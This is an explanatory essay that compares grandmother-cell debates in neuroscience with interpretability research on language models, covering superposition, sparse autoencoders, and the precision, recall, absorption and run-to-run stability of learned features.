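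These figures could be too high, because many neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a recording and familiar pictures probably produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. But if some silent neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects, including them makes the estimate too low. The neurons might also track what a person has encountered recently. In that case, each might respond to one or a few of the several hundred things currently in memory, rather than to dozens of the tens of thousands the person knows.

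The calculation also assumed that all neurons are equally sparse, which seems doubtful. It predicted 15.9 responsive units in a typical session, twice the number observed, but was nearly right about how many pictures would produce a response. This suggests that a few neurons respond to several things while many respond to almost nothing. An average like this can't rule out a small number of neurons that each respond to only one concept, but does make it unlikely that every concept has such neurons.

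### Single neurons and word meanings

Later recordings have found selective neurons and distributed patterns in the same parts of the brain. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) recorded 4,917 units in the medial temporal lobes of 25 patients, who looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. A classifier that learned from the pattern across many neurons could identify the category of pictures it hadn't been trained on. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that information about five visual categories was spread over groups of neurons.

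The brain may represent faces through a mixture of neurons that respond to identity and neurons that respond to visual features. The classical view is that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to who a person is, whatever the picture looks like. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports amygdala neurons that respond to groups of faces with similar visual traits, even when the faces belong to different people. If an experiment included only one face with those traits, such a neuron could easily look like a concept cell.

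Two studies from 2024 used language instead of pictures. Mohsen Jamali and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences and stories. Some neurons responded more to words from one area of meaning, such as food or animals, and their response to a word depended on what it meant in the sentence. Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that neurons in the hippocampus that responded to a particular person's name became active again when a pronoun later in the sentence referred to that person. This is close to how a concept cell should behave, but the sentences mentioned only a few people, so the result provides little evidence about whether each neuron responds to only one person.

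### The case for dedicated neurons

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. His version of the hypothesis is easier to defend than the one they usually reject. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he limits the hypothesis to familiar things, so it doesn't require a spare neuron for every face a person might someday meet. He also distinguishes what a neuron codes for from what it responds to. A neuron dedicated to red would respond most strongly to red, might respond weakly to orange, and would signal red only when its activity passed a threshold.

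Of the four requirements for a dedicated component, Bowers therefore keeps the first and gives up exclusive response.

Bowers uses the distinction to answer the estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes tests on a model of reading that stores about 30,000 words, each with its own unit. The unit for "dog" also responds above its resting level to "log", "fog" and "jog". A typical unit responds to about 50 words, although it was designed to represent only one. That is 0.17% of the vocabulary, near the bottom of the range that Waydo and colleagues think most likely.

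The recordings are therefore compatible with dedicated neurons, but they don't show that the recorded neurons are dedicated. A dedicated neuron's weaker responses should be to things that resemble the thing it responds to most, and the evidence on this is mixed. When researchers tested the Aniston neuron again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. These pairs are related more by association than by looks. One can describe the first neuron as dedicated to Aniston and responding to Kudrow by association, or as dedicated to the cast of *Friends*. If researchers can choose the label freely enough, almost any neuron with related responses will count as dedicated to something.

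### Which things would get a neuron?

Someone's grandmother is a single person, so it is clear what a grandmother cell would stand for. Plaut and McClelland consider a less clear case, the piece of toast that Bowers ate on a particular morning. He had never seen it before, so he must have recognised it from his experience of other toast. A dedicated neuron would therefore have to stand for toast in general. But toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings, and any of these differences can matter on some occasion. However many kinds of toast a theorist assigns neurons to, people can still draw some distinction that has no neuron.

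The theorist could instead give every remembered piece of toast its own neuron and have those neurons jointly recognise the next piece. Plaut and McClelland reply that recognition would then depend on knowledge spread over many neurons, which is already the distributed view. In their own account, similar things have overlapping patterns of activity, and experience adjusts how much they overlap.

Bowers answers that only things a person can identify as familiar need their own neuron. One neuron could represent tulips in general, while the rest of the visual system represents how a particular tulip looks. This avoids needing a neuron for every tulip, but it leaves the fine detail to a distributed code. Colour is a harder case because shades vary continuously. A painter can tell scarlet from crimson and crimson from maroon, and can learn finer distinctions. A neuron for red might still be useful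 as a label, but it couldn't encode everything the painter knows about red.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that the distinction between localist, distributed and grandmother-cell codes is hard to apply to real data because all of these codes lie on one continuum. They would rather measure how sparse a code is, and they expect codes to be distributed in the first sensory areas and sparser and more invariant in higher ones. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, calculate that grandmother cells can store information efficiently, but only alongside other cells that give a distributed code of the input.

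### When two patterns add up

Bowers has another argument, which concerns keeping several things in mind at once. Suppose four words have these patterns over four units:

- "red": 1, 1, 0, 0
- "cot": 0, 0, 1, 1
- "dog": 1, 0, 1, 0
- "pen": 0, 1, 0, 1

If a network stores "red" and "cot" together by adding their patterns, every unit has an activity of 1. "Dog" and "pen" give the same result, so the total doesn't show which pair the network is storing. This ambiguity is called the "superposition catastrophe". Four dedicated units, one for each word, would avoid it because each would show whether its word was present.

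In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a network to hold several words at once and then examined its internal units one at a time. The training didn't require dedicated units, but some developed anyway: one of the 200 internal units responded selectively to the word "cot". The following year, Bowers and colleagues tested whether such a network could recall lists of words it had not been trained on. They built 1,000 possible three-part words and trained one network on 30 of them and another on 300, until each could recall six familiar words about half the time. The network trained on 30 words failed almost completely on new words. The network trained on 300 did very well, and it developed selective units.

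That result counts against the common view that only distributed codes generalise to new cases. It is much weaker evidence for dedicated word units. A network can't have a dedicated unit for a word it wasn't trained on, so the units that helped with new words presumably stood for smaller parts that those words share with old ones. Such a code is localist for sounds or letters but distributed for the new words.

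Concepts can also be kept separate without dedicated neurons. The four patterns above are ambiguous because the first two add up to the same total as the last two. Patterns without such coincidences can overlap and still be separable. Suppose red is the pattern (1, 1) over two neurons and opera is (1, −1), so that each neuron takes part in both. If red and opera occur together, the total is (2, 0). Multiplying this total by red's pattern entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by 2 gives 1, the strength of red. The same procedure with opera's pattern also gives 1, so both concepts are recovered at full strength even though neither has its own neuron.

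### Do beliefs need separate parts?

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if the mind works like certain neural networks with distributed storage, then people don't have beliefs.

The argument begins with how people ordinarily explain what someone does. Suppose Alice wants to read her email and find her assistant. She believes she can read her email at the office, and she also believes she can find her assistant there. When she goes to the office, it makes sense to ask which belief led her to go, since it may have been only one of them. According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, this way of talking presupposes that beliefs are separate states with their own contents, and that one can cause behaviour while the others play no part.

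They then trained a small network to answer "true" or "false" to sixteen statements such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs". It had sixteen input units, four internal units and one output. Every connection helped to produce every answer, so no connection or group of connections stored only the fact that dogs have fur. When they trained a second network on the same statements and one more ("fish have eggs"), its connections differed from the first network's throughout, and they could find no part that held the additional fact. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored fact produced an answer in such a network, and that if our minds are like that, the separate beliefs we ordinarily use to explain what people do don't exist.

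Andy Clark objected that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. Two networks can have quite different connections and still both group dogs with cats, apart from fish, in their internal activity. This similarity is visible when we compare the groupings, but not when we compare lists of connection strengths. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that a pattern of activity lasts only while the network is processing a question, whereas people keep their beliefs when they are thinking about something else. One could reply that the lasting belief is the network's standing tendency to produce that pattern, but then many beliefs would again depend on the same connections.

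Paul Smolensky replied in 1995 that a belief could be a mathematical property of all the connections taken together. Two such properties can be distinct even though they belong to the same connections, just as a rectangle's area and perimeter are distinct though both depend on the same two sides. Others denied that ordinary explanation makes any claim about separate inner parts. A dispositionalist would say that Alice's reason for going depends on what she would have done if her assistant had been away.

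The last reply seems right about the minimum people must mean by "belief". But Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right that if beliefs are inner causes, one belief should be able to act without the others. Separate neurons are one way to meet this requirement, and a network with only four shared internal units is a poor test of whether there are other ways. The argument can also succeed for beliefs and fail for concepts, as with the chess program and its queen, because a network without separable beliefs could still have a separable component for red.

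### Three ideas in two neurons

A direction is a component of this kind. Two neurons have room for two directions at right angles, like those of red and opera above, which don't interfere with each other at all. A third idea can fit only if the directions overlap. The most even arrangement places them 120 degrees apart. With taxes as the third idea, these patterns have that property:

| Idea | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
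|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Opera | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Taxes | 0.26 | −0.97 |

In many layers of a language model, a neuron's activity can be negative. Suppose neuron 1 is positive for red and taxes and negative for opera, while neuron 2 is positive for red and opera and negative for taxes. An experimenter who recorded only one of these neurons would not find a single idea that it was dedicated to.

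The reading for an idea is the same weighted sum as before, using the numbers in its row, except that a negative total counts as zero. When red occurs alone at strength 1, its total is 1, while the totals for opera and taxes are both −0.5 and so count as zero. By symmetry, the method also recovers each of the other ideas when it occurs alone.

Suppose that red occurs at strength 1 and opera at 0.4. Adding 0.4 times opera's pattern to red's gives activities of 0.32 and 0.81. The reading for red is 0.8 instead of 1. The reading for opera is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so opera is not detected. Opera would have to be more than half as strong as red to show up. If all three ideas occur at equal strength, their patterns cancel and both neurons are at zero, just as when none of the ideas occurs.

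This method of reading misses opera, but opera can still be recovered if at most two of the ideas are present. In that case, red at 1 and opera at 0.4 is the only combination that produces activities of 0.32 and 0.81, and a slower method that tried the possible combinations would find it. When all three may be present, many combinations produce the same activities, and no method can tell them apart.

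### Superposition in many dimensions

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied this arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Superposition here means storing more features than a layer has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up inputs into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it. In one experiment, five inputs of differing importance had to pass through two neurons. When all the inputs were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each input was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

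The networks stored more when inputs were rarer because rare inputs seldom occur together. In the example of red and opera, interference does no harm unless both are present. Most of what a language model could represent is absent from any given passage, so training likewise favors letting directions overlap.

A layer with thousands of neurons can fit far more directions than one with two. A layer of *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to each other. But if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Two directions chosen at random in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 1 would mean they were identical.

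Small overlaps add up when many ideas are present. Suppose such a layer stores 100,000 ideas in random directions, and any passage contains 100 of them at strength 1. The reading for an absent idea will vary around zero by about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. If a component counts as responding whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, a component for red will respond about 7 of every 10,000 times red is absent. Red is present only 10 times in every 10,000, so about four in ten of the component's responses will be false alarms. With a threshold of 0.7, fewer than one response in 200 will be false, but the component will miss about 3% of the times red is present.

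This calculation is simpler than any real network, where strengths vary and training can arrange directions better than chance would. It shows that components can fail to be exclusive because many ideas share a layer, even when nothing is wrong with the network's concept of red. It also shows that whether a component looks exclusive depends partly on the threshold a researcher chooses. Researchers have to measure how exclusive the components of real language models are.

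### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers knew which inputs they had given the toy networks, but in a language model they must infer the directions from the neurons' activity alone. One way to do this is with a sparse autoencoder, which is built on the assumption that a small number of directions explain the activity at any one moment.

The researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer at each token. Call one such record *x*. The autoencoder computes a strength for each of its features, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For feature *i*, it multiplies *x* by a list of learned weights, adds a learned constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the strength *f*ᵢ. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, together with a constant *c*:

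*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. They fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

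The penalty shrinks the strengths and can remove weak features. In the three-idea example, suppose an autoencoder has found the right directions for red, opera and taxes, and the activity comes from red at 1 and opera at 0.4. The strengths that minimise the objective are 1 − λ for red and 0.4 − λ for opera, so with λ at 0.1 they are 0.9 and 0.3. Once λ reaches 0.4, opera drops out. Newer designs reduce this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the others to zero. An autoencoder may also miss the strengths that minimise the objective, because it calculates each strength in one step and doesn't search through combinations.

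Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. It found more than 4,000 features, many of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. A year later the company extracted up to 34 million features from one of its commercial models.

Researchers also choose the number of features, so the argument about toast applies here too. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger autoencoders on the same layer, single features often split into several more specific ones. A small autoencoder might have one feature for red, while a larger one might have separate features for red fruit, red flags and red ink. The language model is the same in both cases, so whether it has "a feature for red" depends partly on how many features the researchers allowed.

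Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of a language model with eight billion parameters, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. A feature that appears in only one run may still carry information about red. But anyone who claims it is the model's own unit for red needs to show that it doesn't just reflect one of several equally good ways to divide up the layer's activity.

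### Ideas that don't lie on a line

A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each idea is one direction, which can be more or less active. This suits ideas that are either present or absent better than it suits days of the week, which come in a repeating order. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models arrange the seven days roughly in a circle within a plane, and the months similarly. On a circle, a model can move two days forward by rotating two-sevenths of a full turn, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule.

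Each day then has a direction in the plane, but none of the seven directions can be exclusive to its day. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart (360/7), so if the reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, it is 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday. A threshold above 0.62 would pick out Monday, but it would discard the information about order that makes the circle useful. Engels and colleagues propose treating the whole plane as one two-dimensional feature, because it can't be split into two parts that vary independently or that occur at different times.

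Some networks store information that can't be read along a single direction. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat short lists. Some of the networks used the same direction for an item wherever it came in the list, and encoded its position in the size of the activity along that direction. Reading a later item meant first removing the larger contributions of the earlier ones, so no single projection could recover it.

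Hue is also circular, passing from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. If a model arranged hues this way, with orange 30 degrees from red as on a common type of colour wheel, a direction that gave a reading of 1 for red would give 0.87 for orange. The high reading for orange would correctly reflect its resemblance to red, and a later layer that read both dimensions of the plane could still tell the two apart.

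## How exclusively do components respond?

A direction that has a value of 1 for red and 0.87 for orange responds to red alone only if the threshold for a response lies between those values. Once researchers have chosen a threshold, they can measure a component's precision and recall. Precision is the share of its responses that occur when the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances that produce a response. A strictly exclusive component has a precision of 100%, whatever its recall.

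High precision alone is easy to achieve. A neuron that responds only to the phrase "red tomato" has perfect precision for red but very low recall. Raising a component's threshold also trades recall for precision, so a fairly unselective component can look exclusive on the few inputs that still exceed it.

### Rare topics and false alarms

Most topics are rare, which makes high precision hard to reach. Suppose red is the topic at 1 token in 10,000, and a component responds at 95% of those tokens and 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million tokens, red is the topic at 1,000, and the component responds at 950 of them. It also responds at 9,999 of the other 9,999,000. Only about 9% of its 10,949 responses are at tokens where red is the topic.

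In general, if a concept is present at a share *b* of tokens, and a component has recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

To reach 95% precision with the same recall, the component could respond wrongly at only 50 of the 9,999,000 tokens. That is a false-alarm rate of 5 in a million, 200 times lower than before.

Even so, a response from the original component multiplies the odds that red is the topic by 950. A later layer could combine this response with other evidence to identify the topic correctly nearly every time.

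The choice of test material can hide all this. If researchers test the same component on 1,000 tokens about red and 1,000 others, they should expect 950 correct responses and one false alarm, a precision of 99.9%. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5 in a million, they would need to check about 600,000 tokens that aren't about red and find no responses. With the same confidence, the 80 pictures that produced no response in the Aniston neuron rule out only false-alarm rates above about 4%.

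### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known test of a feature's precision comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which extracted the 34 million features mentioned earlier from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

To calculate precision, someone has to decide when the concept is present. That is simple for a feature that tracks Arabic script, and the company's earlier work had concentrated on features of that kind. For a topic it takes judgement. Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the feature's responses on a four-point scale, and they checked some of the grades by hand:

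- 0: the feature's description is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part far from the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or relates to text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

At high activation, nearly all the responses matched the description. At lower activation, the feature also responded to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Three other features also matched their descriptions less well at lower activation. One, for transport infrastructure, responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to repair instructions that specified which through-holes to use for which parts.

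The researchers picked these four features because they were easy to describe, so the results don't show how precise a typical feature is. They also graded randomly chosen features and neurons, and found the features considerably more specific than the neurons. Few features were copies of neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

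*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". It argues that, by the Anthropic researchers' own grades, the feature's typical response has nothing to do with the bridge, and that the name fits only very strong responses, which make up less than 10% of the total. That figure is an estimate by eye from a published graph, but it is plausible because the bridge is a rare topic, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many irrelevant responses.

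The commentary illustrates why this matters with a feature labelled "code error". Engineers who shut a system down whenever the feature responded would get constant false alarms, but they would miss real errors if they acted only on strong responses.

A reply below the commentary argues that counting every response equally is misleading, because removing weak activations changes a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. It proposes weighting each response by its strength. Suppose a feature responds 10 times to the bridge at strength 10 and 90 times to other things at strength 0.5. Its ordinary precision is 10%, but its weighted precision is 69%, because the bridge accounts for 100 of the total strength of 145.

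Templeton and colleagues make a similar point and add that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same, and the reply itself accepts that small activations matter. The strength-weighted figure probably better summarises what the feature contributes to the layer, but at 69% the feature is still far from exclusive.

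The weak responses have several possible explanations, which have different implications for exclusivity, and grading examples can't show which is right. The strength of a response may reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or how closely the text resembles a central example. In either case, a weak response to another San Francisco landmark is part of how the model represents the bridge, much as a reading of 0.87 for orange reflects its resemblance to red. Overlap between directions could also cause false alarms, as in the calculation with 100,000 ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the features badly, which would be a fault in the method. Or the label may be too narrow, so that some apparent false alarms are correct responses.

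Beckmann and Queloz count the feature as specific if only the bridge produces its strongest activations. This is close to Bowers's idea of a neuron that signals its object only above a threshold. The standard is reasonable, but it allows the feature to respond weakly to other things. Later layers would have to treat strong and weak responses differently for the threshold to be part of how the model works and not just the researcher's choice.

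### Blue, square or blue square?

A feature can also be narrower than its label. The clearest cases involve spelling, because anyone can check whether a word begins with L. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies features for first letters, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One autoencoder had a feature for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". If either were used to detect words beginning with L, it would be precise but would miss the words that the other covers.

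This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had already seen when they trained larger autoencoders. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only the best few features, from one to fifteen. If adding one more feature clearly improved the classification, they counted a split. The second feature helped a great deal for L but made little difference for N.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a larger dictionary (the set of features that an autoencoder learns) can add information that a smaller one missed, rather than only splitting the smaller one's features more finely. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured whether the reconstruction improved. Some features improved it, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked.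 One of these, for the phrase "make sure", appeared in a dictionary of 1,536 features for the language model GPT-2 but had no counterpart in one of 768. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

Some of the duplicates resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

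The training objective from the previous section favours the nine-feature dictionary. Suppose the directions for red and square are at right angles, each has length 1, and a red square produces their sum. With separate features, the strengths are 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The sum has length √2, so a single feature pointing along it needs a strength of about 1.41, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity perfectly, but the larger one has a lower penalty, provided there is room for its three extra features.

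In the six-feature dictionary, one feature responds to all red shapes and to nothing else. The nine-feature dictionary splits red across three features, "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle". Each has perfect precision for red, but if the shapes are equally common, its recall is only a third.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 simpler ones, with about four used for each original direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

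The decomposition accounted for about 55% of the variation among the directions. It shows that a single feature with an obvious label can be a compound, but not that "scientist" is more basic to the model than "Einstein". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units.

### Why "short" did not begin with S

In the same spelling study, Chanin and colleagues examined a feature that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. The feature responded to most of these tokens, but not to "short". The model could still spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on the layer's activity) could identify the word's first letter.

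A different feature, specific to the word "short", carried the missing information. Its direction pointed only slightly towards the probe's direction for S, about a fifth as much as the main S feature. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount along that direction. Silencing it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. Silencing it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of its direction that pointed towards S.

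Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, where a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. The penalty calculation for red squares also explains absorption. Separate features for S and "short" must both be active on "short", but if the feature for "short" includes the direction for S, one active feature is enough and the penalty is lower.

Absorption requires fewer extra features than combining colours and shapes. A dictionary needs many combined features to cover every coloured shape, because colour and shape can vary separately. But the word "short" always begins with S, so the autoencoder can include the "begins with S" direction in its feature for "short" without adding a feature or losing accuracy.

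Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulation, without the complications of a language model. They built data from four known directions and trained an autoencoder with four features to recover them. When the directions were active independently, it recovered all four. They then made one direction, active in 5% of cases, occur only when a second was also active. The second direction was still active in 25% of cases, but its feature now responded only in the 20% where the first was absent. The feature therefore detected the second direction with perfect precision and 80% recall.

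Colour words have the same structure. Anything crimson is red, so an autoencoder could learn a crimson feature that includes the direction for red, and a red feature that does not respond when the text says "crimson". A researcher who looked only at passages where the red feature responded would miss this gap, since they would all be about red.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and some they had trained on two other small language models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. However, all of this evidence concerns first letters, and absorption may be more or less common for other topics,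 such as colours.

They also found that autoencoders that allowed few active features at a time tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those that allowed many tended to have lower precision and higher recall. None of them matched the linear probe's F1 score. The people who train an autoencoder set the number of active features, directly or through the penalty, so they partly decide how exclusive its features will appear.

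Recall is harder to measure for topics than for spelling, because researchers have to find passages about the topic without using the feature to select them. Templeton and colleagues didn't attempt this systematically. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a substitute in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 snippets of text that activated a feature and had it write ten more like them, without telling it what the feature was supposed to mean. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

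In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, all but 82 of the 1,347 features that were easy to describe responded to more than half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges mostly agreed that the failures were real, rating 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

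Only about 6% of the easily described features had a recall of half or less. That figure may be too favourable, because the test excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Nearly four-fifths of the features sampled from this dictionary dropped out for such reasons. Tian and colleagues also found that average recall fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of autoencoder. Splitting and absorption would produce this decline.

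### Features that appear only once

Splitting depends on the size of the dictionary, but the features a run finds also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose also tested a smaller model with a smaller dictionary, where two runs shared 42% of their features, compared with 30% for the Llama model described in the previous section. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a typical run's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

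Many of these unmatched features were easy to describe, so they weren't obviously noise, but features that appeared in more runs tended to be easier to describe. Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. It was also higher for autoencoders with a penalty on activity than for those that kept a fixed number of active features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values, and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. They also compared several designs with the same number of features:

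| How the design limits activity | Active features per token | Variation reconstructed | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number of features | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Several fixed numbers, trained together | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| A learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The older penalty design is by far the most consistent, but it reconstructs the layer's activity less well. Longer training didn't remove the disagreement in the fixed-number design, where about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

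Unstable features responded less often than stable ones and were more likely to track word fragments or punctuation. Removing random sets of unstable features also changed the model's predictions much less than removing random sets of stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they respond.

The most useful finding for exclusivity is that the unstable features together occupied much the same region of the layer's activity from one run to the next, even though individual ones didn't reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

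If a language model stores hues in a plane, one run might learn a feature that points at red, while another might learn one that points between red and orange. The two features would have different precision for red, even though both describe the same plane in the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their experiments don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

### The model or the method?

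Much of what looks like exclusivity, or the lack of it, comes from the method. The researcher chooses the threshold, the test material, the size of the dictionary and the limit on active features, and any of these choices can change a component's precision or recall without changing the language model. The clearest example is "short". The main S feature did not respond to it, but the direction for S was present in the model's activity, and the model used it.

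A feature that seems to respond only to one concept is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents that concept as a separate unit, since the feature may be one of nine coloured shapes. Failing to find such a feature is also weak evidence that the model has no such unit, since absorption or an unlucky starting value could have hidden it. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a linear probe to separate red from everything else, but they then impose their own category, and a successful probe shows only that the information is available.

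The method alone doesn't explain the results either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Across a wide range of matching standards, the autoencoders found many stable features in the trained model and very few in the random one. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features still scored well, so a convincing label doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

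Recent methods have mostly improved agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the layer about as well as an ordinary one and contained far more stable features. The method requires training several autoencoders first, and the result doesn't establish whether a single run could do as well.

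They also describe other approaches from 2025. Thomas Fel and colleagues tied features to typical examples in the data. Seonglae Cho and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that the language model had generated itself. Sophie Wang and colleagues put features in a fixed order and required the first few to give a rough reconstruction, the first several a better one, and so on. In principle, this ordering should also discourage absorption. If the S feature comes early and the feature for "short" comes late, the early features have to account for "short" without the later one.

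A feature can recur across runs without being exclusive or complete. The penalty design is the most stable in the table, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in autoencoders of that type. All runs minimise the same objective, so they may all learn a red feature that doesn't activate for "crimson", and that feature would count as perfectly stable.

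## Responding to an idea rather than to a word

A feature for red that misses "crimson" has imperfect recall, but it still responds to the colour. A component that responded to the token "red" whenever it appeared, and to nothing else, would have perfect precision and recall for that token, but it would be detecting a string of three letters rather than the colour.

Suppose the token "red" appears 100 times in a collection of text. It names the colour 60 times, begins a longer word such as "reduced" 25 times, and belongs to a name or an idiom 15 times. The same text mentions the colour another 40 times in other ways, such as "crimson" or "the shade of fresh blood". If the component responds only to the token, and does so every time, its precision for the colour is 60%, because 60 of its 100 responses concern the colour. Its recall is also 60%, because it responds to 60 of the colour's 100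 mentions. If it responds equally strongly to every "red", raising its threshold won't improve its precision.

### Two "red" features in GPT-2

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of openly available language models, lists a GPT-2 feature with two descriptions. One mentions "the concept of 'red'" and things that people can describe as red, while the other mentions only instances of the word. Another language model usually writes such descriptions after processing examples of text that activate the feature.

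Neuronpedia gives another GPT-2 feature a similar pair of descriptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "words related to the color red", while GPT-4o mini described it as references to the word "Red". For both features, the descriptions differ on whether the feature tracks an idea or a word.

The site also lists the tokens that each feature most strongly promotes as the next token. This score comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that GPT-2 uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token. The top five for each feature are:

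| Feature for "the concept of 'red'" | Score | Feature for "the color red" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "uced" (reduced) | 1.16 | "Sox" (Red Sox) | 1.09 |
| "uces" (reduces) | 1.08 | "uces" (reduces) | 1.07 |
| "irect" (redirect) | 1.06 | "ucer" (reducer) | 1.01 |
| "ucing" (reducing) | 1.05 | "ucing" (reducing) | 1.01 |
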